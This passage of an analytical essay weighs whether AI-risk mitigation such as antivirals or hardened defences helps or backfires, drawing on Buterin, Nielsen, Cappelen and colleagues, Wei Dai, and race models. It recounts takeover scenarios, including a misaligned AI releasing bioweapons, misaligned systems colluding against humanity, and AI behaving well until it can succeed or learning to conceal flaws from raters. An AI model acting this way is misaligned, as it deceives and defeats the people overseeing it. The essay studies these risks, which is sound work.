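All of these positions are compatible with some delay. Toner favours it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends both building resilience and delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers. It adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

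### Whether attack or defence gains more

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. They are free to everyone, including criminals, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Early in this transition, teenagers brought down major websites.

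Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders have the same tool, which finds 90 of them. If the developer runs it first and repairs everything it finds, the attackers' copy finds nothing. If the attackers have a better tool that finds five more, they can exploit those five. If a hospital installs the repairs a year late, attackers can exploit any of the 90 flaws there until then. A more powerful tool can help either side, depending on who uses it first and how quickly people install the repairs.

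Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, advocates defensive acceleration, which he describes in *d/acc* (2025) as speeding up technology while prioritising technologies that are better for defending people than for harming them. He applied the idea in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Kokotajlo reposted the response with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin expects cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, because developers will be able to run highly capable bug-finders on their code before releasing it. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among smart people in the field.

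Defence looks harder in biology than in software. A software company can send one fix to every copy of a program, but each dose of a drug must be made and delivered to a patient, and the drug may not work against the next virus. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) sees no reason to expect that every attack has an equally easy defence. He gives the example of nuclear weapons, a relatively simple offensive technology that is very hard to defend against.

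Nielsen worries that superhuman AI might quickly discover a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Aligning the AI wouldn't remove the danger, because other people could build or modify a system that shares the dangerous knowledge. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars adapting an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

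Nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, and Nielsen admits that whether one exists is largely a matter of intuition for now. He also grants that people have handled thousands of innovations by fixing problems as they arose, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. He supports defensive acceleration, but objects to relying on alignment alone or assuming that institutions will always have time to catch up. Clean indoor air might turn one recipe for ruin into a survivable outbreak, but it wouldn't protect against a recipe that doesn't involve germs.

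It is unknown whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. According to Bernardi's summary, the debate over releasing AI models openly is largely ideological because there is so little evidence on this question.

### Who builds and runs the defences

In the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They quietly infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them, killing most people within hours. Drones kill the few survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

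He suggests that better air could reduce the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could reduce transmission by a factor of 18. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Someone with measles is usually estimated to infect about 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so a factor of 18 would be just about enough.

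These are guesses, and the total effect depends heavily on coverage. Suppose the measures work as well as Buterin hopes in the places where 80% of transmission happens, and do nothing elsewhere. For a disease that starts at 15 new infections per case, the number would fall to about 3.7, which is still enough for a pandemic. Adequately protecting the remaining places would help far more than further improving the best-protected buildings.

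Buterin says the defences also need local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control, systems it can't disable all at once by hacking, and a public it hasn't persuaded to do nothing. To counter such persuasion, he proposes that people have their own AI, which may be slightly less capable than the hostile one but is loyal to them.

Critics reply that there may be no such loyal AI. The researcher Abram Demski points out that in *AI 2027* all the best systems belong to one coalition, so those systems could fail to invent a defensive technology that would hinder a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business. He thinks even an aligned rival would probably lose if it were six months behind.

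Tom Davidson, another commenter, is more hopeful. He suggests that a company could ask both its AI and outside experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the AI left out a great idea that the experts found, that would be a reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo answers that employees could rarely tell a deceptive AI from one whose priorities merely differed from theirs, and wouldn't agree on what to do about it.

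Davidson's test seems useful for defences that people already understand. Engineers can measure whether an air filter removes particles without trusting the AI that designed it. The test is much less useful for a technology that no human would have thought of, or for software with a flaw that no human can find. Several of Buterin's more ambitious proposals, such as a wearable device that makes and injects treatments in real time, would require a lot of trust in whoever designed them.

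Having several AI companies would help only if at least one had a trustworthy system. Lukas Finnveden, a third commenter, thinks several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that one of them might side with people and expose the others. Finnveden favours offering AI systems deals to do this, but thinks there is less than a 50% chance that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover.

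Kokotajlo concedes that careful preparation by a company with an aligned AI could defeat any particular strategy, such as an attack with biological weapons, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But a country could survive a first strike and still lose the war that followed. France, for example, might protect its power grid and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

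### When the attacker looks for another way in

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superhuman AI under present conditions, deny that hardening society's defenses could make it safe. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they write that even a massive effort "probably wouldn't help much" against an adversarial AI smarter than people. If American laboratories refused to make dangerous DNA, one elsewhere might do so for enough money. If every laboratory refused, the AI could buy robots and set up its own. It might also found a religion, or do something nobody has anticipated. They add that any AI capable of repairing the whole internet so well that a superintelligence couldn't find a gap would almost surely be dangerous itself.

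This is a good argument against feeling safe just because we have blocked every route we could think of, but a weaker argument that blocking them achieves little. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move, but a grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent club player. Secure software, clean air and local control of police forces would all handicap an attacker, though nobody knows how large the handicap would have to be. Kokotajlo fears that an AI trusted by its developer and the government would have both the greater skill and the stronger position by the time anyone noticed the danger.

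Yudkowsky also doubts that people would prepare. In a comment on Buterin's essay, he asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. These cases are some reason to doubt that people will prepare well by default, but they are weaker evidence about whether preparation would work if governments paid for it.

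### The same pathogen from two attackers

A terrorist group that designs an airborne virus with the help of an AI model could adapt its plans to known defences by choosing a careless DNA supplier or a virus that resists a stockpiled drug. After the release, though, the group has little influence over what happens. Hospitals can isolate patients, and researchers can study the virus, which cannot plan ways to evade them. The group's AI will probably be no better than the defenders', because large companies and governments usually get the best models first.

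The group also has to make the virus. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the group would need materials, specialized equipment and practical skill, which an AI's instructions may not supply. Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise, and tried to bring about an apocalypse. Its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears AI will give such groups the competence they have lacked.

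If he is right, the number of attempts matters as well as the strength of the defences. Suppose society stops 99% of attacks before they spread. It would have about a 95% chance of stopping all of five independent attempts, but only about a 0.7% chance of stopping all of 500. Because some attacks will get through when there are that many, remedies such as antivirals and protective equipment become essential. These remedies could turn a catastrophe into a series of terrible but survivable outbreaks, provided that no single virus is a recipe for ruin.

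If a misaligned superhuman AI, rather than terrorists, released the virus, the same filter and drug would work just as well. But an AI that knew about these defenses would have little reason to choose this virus. It could pick a different one, attack the factories that make the drug, or spread false reports about where the outbreak is. It could also respond to each countermeasure as people introduced it.

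If other capable AI systems are trustworthy and have been helping to build defences for years, people have a real chance of stopping the outbreak, or at least of surviving it. If the hostile AI designed the detectors and runs the laboratories, people can rely only on what they can check and operate without it, such as masks, food stores and filters installed beforehand.

Buterin argues that defences can be useful without guaranteeing victory, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. This is plausible for an AI with a lot to lose. However, an AI that can gain power without killing anyone may wait, and take over the economy, the army and eventually the defences. People would then survive a virus attack, or never face one, and still permanently lose control of their future.

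## The argument that mitigation can make the outcome worse

A measure that is too weak to stop a final catastrophe can still be worth having, unless it also makes things worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that mitigation might do this by attracting money to AI, postponing the first failure until systems are more powerful, or spreading the possible dates of failure over more years. *AI Survival Stories* adds that people who never suffer a serious AI accident may never ban dangerous research.

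The four arguments need to be tested separately, because one can apply to a measure when another does not. For example, a government's stock of antivirals probably attracts no investors to AI companies, but it could make an outbreak less frightening and so weaken the case for a ban.

### Money that follows safety

The paper makes the funding argument in a single sentence of its reply to Holism. Some holists think that if an AI Armageddon is certain, we may as well save as many people as we can before it happens. Cappelen and colleagues answer that saving them could bring Armageddon closer, because AI that seems safe attracts money, which speeds up progress and makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

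In their concession about Alice's antiviral, they make an exception for measures that encourage faster development and promise to say more about such measures. But the discussion that follows is about the timing of failures, so the sentence on funding is the paper's only explanation of how a safety measure would speed up AI development. They present this explanation as a possibility and give no evidence for it.

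If mitigation did bring the catastrophe forward, even a small effect would matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI will kill all 8 billion people in 20 years whatever anyone does, and that an antiviral saves a million people today. Those people gain 20 million years of life in total. If the catastrophe came one day earlier, everyone would lose a day, or about 22 million years in total, which is more than the antiviral added.

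But the argument depends on how safe AI looks to the people who pay for it, and measures differ greatly in how much they affect that. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred point out that training models on people's ratings has arguably been crucial to making them reliably useful and therefore commercially successful. They also expect the money for AI to run out unless companies keep launching products that persuade investors of future profits. Both points support the funding argument when the measure is a safety technique that improves the product, but hardly when it is an antiviral, an air filter or a store of food, which would work equally well if no AI company existed.

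Investors may also pay little attention to safety, and if they would invest anyway, a safety measure can't attract much more money. One commenter on an online forum took the argument in the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues seriously enough to worry about his or her own alignment methods, but added that people seem to be rushing ahead without knowing of any promising method.

Even where safety encourages growth, the growth may be worth having. Cappelen and colleagues accept that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and therefore to deadlier crashes, and that most people think mass air travel is worth an occasional crash. They would be more troubled if we were moving towards vehicles that carry millions of people at once. So the funding argument also needs the premise that the extra development leads to losses from which society can't recover.

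### A later failure from a more powerful system

The delay argument starts from the plausible claim that mitigation is rarely fully independent of prevention. For example, terrorists who learn that a government has stockpiled a drug may wait until they can make a virus that resists it, so the drug can delay the attack as well as change its effects. By then, the AI system that helps them will be more powerful. According to Cappelen and colleagues, if damage rises in proportion to the delay, the expected damage is greater with mitigation than without it.

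The objection that safety measures bring a catastrophe forward is compatible with the objection that they delay it. Extra money makes systems powerful sooner. In the delay argument, a later failure is worse only because systems have longer to gain power before it happens.

More importantly, the calculation leaves out the damage that mitigation prevents. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the damage at the point of failure by the probability of failure, and count the damage as higher because the failure comes later. To compare the two cases fairly, we also have to subtract the damage prevented.

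Let *D*(*t*) be the damage that a failure in year *t* would do without mitigation. Suppose a measure delays the failure by *d* years and removes a share *m* of the damage when it comes. The measure reduces the damage if

(1 − *m*) × *D*(*t* + *d*) < *D*(*t*), or equivalently *m* > 1 − *D*(*t*) / *D*(*t* + *d*).

The share of the damage that mitigation has to remove depends on how fast damage grows. The table compares damage that doubles every year with damage that rises in proportion to time, for a failure that would happen in year 10 without mitigation. Both growth rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

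| Delay | Share to remove if damage doubles every year | Share to remove if damage is proportional to time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | more than 50% | more than 9% |
| 2 years | more than 75% | more than 17% |
| 3 years | more than 87.5% | more than 23% |
| 10 years | more than 99.9% | more than 50% |

Suppose a failure this year would kill 100,000 people, and that number doubles with each year of delay. If a drug prevents 80% of the deaths but delays the failure by two years, 80,000 people die (20% of 400,000), which is fewer than without the drug. If the same drug delays the failure by three years, 160,000 people die (20% of 800,000), which is more than without it.

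The delay argument is therefore sound for weak measures that cause long delays while danger grows fast. With the proportional growth that Cappelen and colleagues assume, the hurdle is low, and a fairly mediocre antiviral could clear it. They could reply that *m* would not stay constant, because a drug that works well against this year's viruses may do little against those of a more powerful system. That worry is reasonable, and such a loss of effectiveness would make the hurdle harder to clear after a long delay, but the delay also gives doctors time to improve the drug.

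The table also leaves out any reduction in the probability of failure. If damage doubles annually and a measure both delays the failure by one year and cuts its probability by a fifth, the measure has to remove 37.5% of the damage instead of 50%.

Cappelen and colleagues say that mitigation may sometimes speed up disasters as well as delay them, but they work out the consequences only for delays. By their own reasoning, an earlier failure involves a weaker system. A measure that made the failure happen sooner without speeding up AI progress would therefore reduce the harm, and would reduce it further if it also made the failure less severe.

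The argument also stops working once a failure would kill everyone. If humanity will die out in either 2040 or 2050, the later date is better because everybody gets ten more years. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to the point where a failure might cause that much damage. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, because a hostile system could enslave and torture people forever instead of killing them. Delaying extinction itself is still a gain, but delay does harm when it turns a failure that people would have survived into one that kills everyone.

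### Failures spread over more years

Mitigation could leave the average date of failure unchanged and still make very early and very late failures more likely. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this is bad because the damage AI can do rises steeply over time, so the extra harm from late failures outweighs the harm avoided when failures come early. They compare the situation to a betting game in which the player loses the square of the number of coin flips.

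Suppose that a failure does damage equal to the square of the year in which it happens. A failure that is certain to happen in year 5 does damage of 25. If the failure is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8, the average year is still 5, but the expected damage is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34. Under this assumption, the expected damage is always the square of the average year plus the variance of the year, which here is 25 + 9 = 34.

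This result depends entirely on how damage grows with time. If damage equals the number of the year, a certain failure in year 5 does 5 units of damage, and an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 has the same expected damage. The paper's two arguments about timing therefore don't fit together well, because its delay argument assumes that damage is proportional to time, and on that assumption spreading failures around the same average date doesn't increase expected damage.

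A limit on the damage can reverse the conclusion. Suppose damage cannot exceed 30, because by then nobody is left to harm. The failure in year 5 still causes damage of 25, but the one in year 8 now causes 30 instead of 64. The expected damage with the wider spread falls to (4 + 30) / 2 = 17, which is less than 25, so people are better off with the wider spread. In this example, spreading failures out reduces expected damage when the limit is between 25 and 46, and increases it when the limit is above 46.

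The limit depends partly on a moral judgment. If we measure extinction's damage only by the number of people it kills, the curve flattens when everyone is dead. But someone who also counts the people who would have lived later will think extinction is far worse than the deaths alone. If they put the damage in year 8 at 1,000, the expected damage is 502, and the spread argument becomes stronger.

Like the delay argument, this one leaves out the damage that mitigation removes. Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion that effective mitigation must avoid both raising the average time to failure and spreading failures out is therefore too strict. Even in the version without a limit, a measure that raises the expected damage from 25 to 34 by spreading failures out is worthwhile if it also reduces the damage from each failure by a little over a quarter.

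The argument also doesn't include an explanation of why mitigation would spread failures out. One could invent a mechanism, such as a monitoring system that stops most early failures but makes operators careless enough to cause a few. Until someone describes such a mechanism for a particular measure, there is little reason to count this possibility against that measure.

### The first disaster and the total harm

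The arguments about delay and spread both depend on judging a measure by the first failure, but a measure that makes the first disaster larger can still reduce the total harm. In the holists' terrorist example, saving the 2,000 villagers means the first attack hits the town of 30,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that real cases are less clear, because the later attacks are not certain and the town might take the destruction of the village as a warning and improve its security.

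On these numbers, a warning that protects only the town must reduce the chance of the attack there by about 6.7 percentage points (2,000 / 30,000) to save as many people as the first disaster kills. If it reduces the chance of both later attacks by the same amount, about half a percentage point is enough (2,000 / 430,000). When the later disasters are much larger than the first, a warning can be worth a lot even if it seldom works. This makes lost warnings a more serious objection to mitigation than delay or spread, and also a morally uncomfortable one.

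### The Crucial Scenario

*AI Survival Stories* applies the idea to AI in a story called the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, someone develops an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, and because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. Companies then build a more powerful system that can get past the 2030 technology. They release it in 2040, and it destroys humanity.

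Cappelen and colleagues conclude that much safety research has a hidden drawback, because it lowers the chance of a ban on research that makes AI more capable. They argue that safe AI is not a stable outcome. Developers with fairly powerful, perfectly safe systems would have no reason to stop there, so they would keep adding power, with no guarantee that the new systems would also be safe. They might also be able to make a perfectly controlled system much more powerful by giving up a little control, and the temptation to do so could eventually be overwhelming. Cappelen and colleagues add that developers have already behaved this way with systems that had almost no chance of causing serious harm.

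This is a plausible account of what companies do when nothing goes wrong. The Crucial Scenario also depends on them, or their governments, behaving differently when something does. Cappelen and colleagues say the size of the opportunity cost is hard to estimate, and that it depends on how likely accidents are to produce bans, how much bans matter for survival, and what people would lose in the accident and by giving up further AI. They don't conclude that we should let any particular accident happen, since preventing it may barely change the chance of a ban.

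With 100,000 people in the small city and 8 billion in the world, destroying the city would save lives on average if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than one in 80,000. Nobody can estimate an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. The disaster might lead to a treaty, but it might also convince governments that they need the most powerful AI before their enemies get it, which could raise the probability of extinction by much more than one in 80,000. Formal models of warning accidents can clarify which facts such a judgment depends on, but they can't provide those facts.

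The story also depends on nobody learning from the failed attack. Cappelen and colleagues themselves think a near-accident might be enough to prompt a ban. If officials announced that an AI system had tried to destroy a city and nearly succeeded, the public might be almost as alarmed as if it had. In that case, the mistake in the Crucial Scenario is the decade of inaction after 2030, not the safety technology.

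Mitigation leaves more evidence than prevention does. A model that refuses to help a terrorist may prevent an outbreak that nobody ever hears about. With an antiviral, the outbreak still happens, and investigators can trace its cause. The outbreak still serves as a warning, though a weaker one because fewer people die.

### Turning accidents into bans

*AI Survival Stories* proposes that people who take bans seriously should put more work into accident leveraging, which means using an AI accident that has occurred to win limits on further development. A ban is difficult because people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, governments and companies want AI's benefits, and each fears that rivals will continue developing it. An accident could reduce the disagreement by showing the danger. It could also help rivals coordinate by drawing everyone's attention to one capability that they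 could agree to prohibit.

Cappelen and colleagues name three features that make an accident more likely to lead to a ban:

- **Size.** A tiny accident will convince few people. If an AI system killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban it, but accidents that large are also less likely to happen.
- **A clear cause.** People have to see that an AI system was responsible, and they will be tempted to blame human error.
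- **No easy fix.** If a company could have avoided the accident by adjusting the system, it will promise to adjust the system.

An effective antiviral makes the accident smaller. It doesn't affect the evidence that AI caused the accident, provided that somebody investigates. Its effect on the last feature is harder to judge. The drug doesn't repair the AI system, but a company could point to it as proof that society can handle such outbreaks. Whoever distributes the drug could reduce this problem by publishing an estimate of how many people would have died without it.

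The historical evidence for the proposal is mixed. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. They also admit that air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars more than a million, and that neither has led to a general ban. They want humanity to survive for something like a thousand years, and none of the lessons they cite has influenced a technology for that long.

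Cappelen and colleagues write that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability to licensing, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Licensing requires companies to show that a model is safe before release, while liability makes them pay for damage afterwards. They add that supporters should hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. Preferring liability is risky if the first serious accident could kill everyone, because no one would survive to enforce it.

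### Objections to relying on accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred accept that a ban may be necessary, but they doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents significantly more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also see practical problems. If an AI system kills a few people, those who profit from it can describe the accident as a technical glitch. If it nearly wipes out humanity, it may be too late to regain control. No one can ensure that an accident falls between these extremes, as it must to be a useful warning.

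Critics of this argument think its biggest problem is that there may be no warning at all. A misaligned system could behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed, so its first visible failure would be the final one. In that case, leaving society exposed to smaller accidents would let people die without making anyone safer.

Two of their other remarks favour mitigation more directly. Preventing minor accidents can teach people how to prevent catastrophic ones, so they don't have to learn from the destruction of a city. It is also hard to cite an accident convincingly in a campaign for safety after doing nothing to prevent it. The public would be more likely to trust a doctor who had spent years developing antivirals than one who had waited for an outbreak to prove a point.

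In their December 2025 reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They want to put more resources into turning an accident into effective policy after it happens. They admit that this might make accidents more likely, but deny that it amounts to allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. In their usage, people typically allow an accident when others would ordinarily expect them to help and they know that helping would have prevented it.

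This answers the ethical objection to planning for what to do after an accident. It does less to justify preferring a form of regulation on the grounds that it prevents fewer accidents. It also undermines most of the case against ordinary mitigation. On this definition, a health agency that withheld a working antiviral during an outbreak would be allowing the deaths, because everyone expects it to provide that help. A government can both stockpile the drug and prepare to campaign for a ban if an outbreak occurs.

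Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative runs into a similar difficulty. They propose using anger over jobs lost to AI to press for a ban, because workers are numerous, organised and harder to dismiss than a technical fault. The anger will build only if automation is fast and painful, so they suggest that it might be better for now to oppose policies that slow or soften it, such as labour protections and a universal basic income. Here, too, relief from a present harm is supposed to remove the pressure for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of unrest over automation leading to a permanent ban in any field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that angry American workers have little influence on Chinese policy, and that AI becomes harder to remove once it is everywhere in the economy.

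### Solving the problems that everyone can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that a safety measure could hasten a catastrophe even without an accident. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to release a system, or let others release it, while such a problem looks unsolved. Other problems are illegible because they are obscure or hard to understand, or because people have a blind spot about them. Leaders may release a system without noticing these problems.

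Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. He thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

His examples of visible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons on demand. He left hidden problems out of the original post because readers tend to dismiss unfamiliar problems as unreal, but many readers asked for examples. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists some that he has tried to explain over the years. One is that attackers will probably have an advantage over defenders, which would make defensive acceleration less valuable. Others are the concentration of power after highly capable AI arrives and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

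Extra research on a visible problem can make the outcome worse if companies wait for that problem to be solved before releasing a powerful system. Suppose the visible problem will take four years to solve and a hidden one will take six. If companies release the system as soon as the visible problem is solved, people are exposed to the hidden danger for two years. If extra research solves the visible problem in two years, they are exposed to the hidden danger for four. But if companies will release the system in year 3 regardless, the extra research doesn't change exposure to the hidden danger, and it spares people a year of exposure to the visible one.

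Several readers of Dai's post doubted that safety problems hold up releases. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai responded by narrowing the argument to problems that really would hold up a release. The narrower argument is easier to defend but applies to fewer measures.

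Another commenter argued that many visible problems don't slow development at all. Dai had been thinking of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model specification (the document that describes how its models should behave), so Carlsmith's absence would make the specification worse without delaying dangerous AI.

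A commenter objected more generally that we should be suspicious of any argument that an obvious improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly, and wrote that the usual reply is that "good things are good". Dai pointed out that researchers who make AI more capable could say the same, since their work also does harm only if somebody releases a system too early or fails to secure it. He is right that we can't ignore indirect effects. But an antiviral saves lives directly, while its effect on a company's release date is a guess, so it seems reasonable to ask for better evidence of that effect.

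Work on visible problems may also help with hidden ones. Dai mentions a counterargument from the researcher Paul Christiano, which he summarises as saying that people sometimes need to solve the visible problem first, as when aligning today's models teaches skills needed for aligning much more capable ones. One reader also suggested that if researchers repeatedly try and fail to stop people from getting around a model's safeguards, their results become an argument for caution.

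One commenter took a harsher version of Dai's view, worrying less about false confidence than about visible fixes that make hidden problems worse. The main example was training on human ratings. A model that learns to please its raters may look better while becoming better at concealing its flaws. This objection applies to particular techniques, and researchers can test it by examining the models.

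Dai's argument has influenced at least one reader, who reported caring slightly less about protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats involving AI. The argument might justify that response for some safeguards. If a company is holding back a model only because it gives useful advice on pathogens, training the model to refuse could lead the company to release it sooner. Antiviral stockpiles are less directly connected to release decisions, because companies don't usually wait for hospitals to build them. The argument would apply to these stockpiles if regulators began to accept them as a reason to approve a riskier model.

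## Models of how developers respond when accidents become less costly

The Crucial Scenario and Dai's argument both depend on a guess about what developers do once AI looks safer. Economists make such guesses explicit in formal models, in which each developer chooses what serves it best given stated payoffs. Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, but economists can use the models to work out what has to be true for mitigation to backfire.

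### One developer choosing a speed

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer chooses a speed of development *s*. Speed brings it a benefit of *b* × ln(*s*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so every doubling of speed adds the same amount. Ordinary accidents cost the developer *L* for each unit of speed, and mitigation removes a share *r* of that cost. The developer maximises

*b* × ln(*s*) − *s* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

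As speed *s* increases, the benefit rises at the rate *b*/*s* and the cost rises at the rate *L*(1 − *r*). The developer speeds up until the two rates are equal, at *s* = *b* / (*L*(1 − *r*)).

If mitigation halves the loss from each accident, the developer goes twice as fast. It has twice as many accidents, each causing half the loss, so its expected ordinary losses stay the same. But if the probability of a final catastrophe is proportional to speed, and the developer ignores that risk, the probability doubles.

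This result depends heavily on the logarithm. If the benefit is −*b*/*s* instead, the returns to speed diminish faster, and the best speed is the square root of *b* / (*L*(1 − *r*)). Halving ordinary losses at any given speed then raises the best speed by about 41%, so ordinary losses fall by only about 29% and final risk still rises by about 41%.

| Effect of halving the cost of ordinary accidents | Speed | Ordinary losses | Final risk |
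|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit *b* × ln(*s*) | +100% | 0% | +100% |
| Benefit −*b*/*s* | +41% | −29% | +41% |
| *b* × ln(*s*), with a speed limit at the old speed | 0% | −50% | 0% |
| *b* × ln(*s*), with liability for final risk equal to *L* | +33% | −33% | +33% |
| *b* × ln(*s*), with liability for final risk of 9 × *L* | +5% | −47% | +5% |

A speed limit makes mitigation a pure gain, because the developer can't use the extra safety to go faster. Liability discourages the developer from speeding up but doesn't fully prevent it. If the developer must also pay *F* per unit of speed for the final risk it creates, its best speed is *b* / (*L*(1 − *r*) + *F*), and mitigation reduces only the *L*(1 − *r*) part of the cost of speed.

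Any other cost that grows with speed has the same effect as *F*. A company that spends nine times as much on chips, electricity and staff as it loses in accidents would also speed up by only about 5%. The doubling in the first row requires accidents to be the only cost that grows with speed, which is hardly true of any AI company.

Even a small increase in speed can matter if a final catastrophe is bad enough. Suppose the developer's benefit is also society's benefit, and nobody makes the developer pay for final risk. In the logarithmic version, slightly better mitigation then helps society only if the expected loss from a final catastrophe is smaller than that from ordinary accidents. In the version with −*b*/*s*, mitigation can still help if the expected loss from a final catastrophe is up to twice that from ordinary accidents. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing 8 billion people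 amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, so in the logarithmic version mitigation would do net harm unless ordinary accidents were killing more people than that. If speed has other costs, mitigation is more likely to help.

### Races in which safety raises the risk

A developer with rivals also has to think about losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking fewer precautions improves a team's chance of winning. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

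A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If none of the *n* teams knows its own capability or any rival's, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. In this example, information increases the risk, since the probability for two teams rises from 50% to 67% if they learn their capabilities.

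The model doesn't include mitigation, but we can add it by supposing that a disaster becomes less bad, so a team values it at *m* instead of 0. A team's choice depends on how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so the enmity in the formula becomes *e*/(1 − *m*). Making a disaster half as bad has the same effect on the teams as doubling their enmity.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams would take full precautions without mitigation, and there would be no disaster. If mitigation halves the damage from a disaster, the probability of one rises to 50%. With five teams, the probability rises from 60% to 80%, but the expected loss falls from 0.6 to 0.4 because each disaster does half the damage. In this model, mitigation does the most harm when teams would otherwise have been careful, and it helps most when they were already reckless.

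The model's main weakness is that the race happens only once. Teams choose their precautions at the start, the first AI built determines the outcome, and no team can reconsider after seeing a rival's accident. The model also includes only one kind of disaster, whereas an antiviral would change a team's calculation only for the disasters it can treat.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a longer race between two states. In each period, a state can wait, use a cautious version of a risky technology, or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Waiting may bring more knowledge, and a state that fully masters the technology can use it safely.

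In one of the paper's examples, with low enmity (0.3) and one state ahead, a safer technology often makes the race less safe. The total probabilities in the table follow from the paper's parameters.

| Chance of disaster each time a state uses the powerful version | What the states do | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the cautious version | about 4% |
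| 18% | The leader uses the cautious version; if the laggard catches up, both use the powerful one | about 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they have | about 17% |
| 5% | Both always use the most powerful version they have | about 5% |

Engineers who reduced the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster about four times as likely. They would have to get the danger below 5% to bring the chance of disaster back to its original level. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective measure has reduced the expected harm. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results reduce the danger substantially. When enmity is high, states may already be using the powerful version, in which case making it safer lowers the chance of disaster.

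These improvements make a disaster less likely, so they are prevention. Mitigation can be modeled with the same substitution as before, in which halving the harm from a disaster is like raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.6, the leader uses the cautious version even when the powerful one is too dangerous for anyone to use. This roughly doubles the total chance of disaster, from 4% to about 8%, while each disaster does half as much harm, much as in the logarithmic model of a single developer. If a fixed share of disasters turned out to be final, and the states had not allowed for that, the risk of a final catastrophe would double.

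Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns with more than two racers and with disasters that hurt only the state responsible. But they hold the speed of research fixed, so their result covers only when states use a technology, while the worry about mitigation also concerns how fast it is developed. They also report the safest outcome that rational rivals could reach, and real rivals may do worse.

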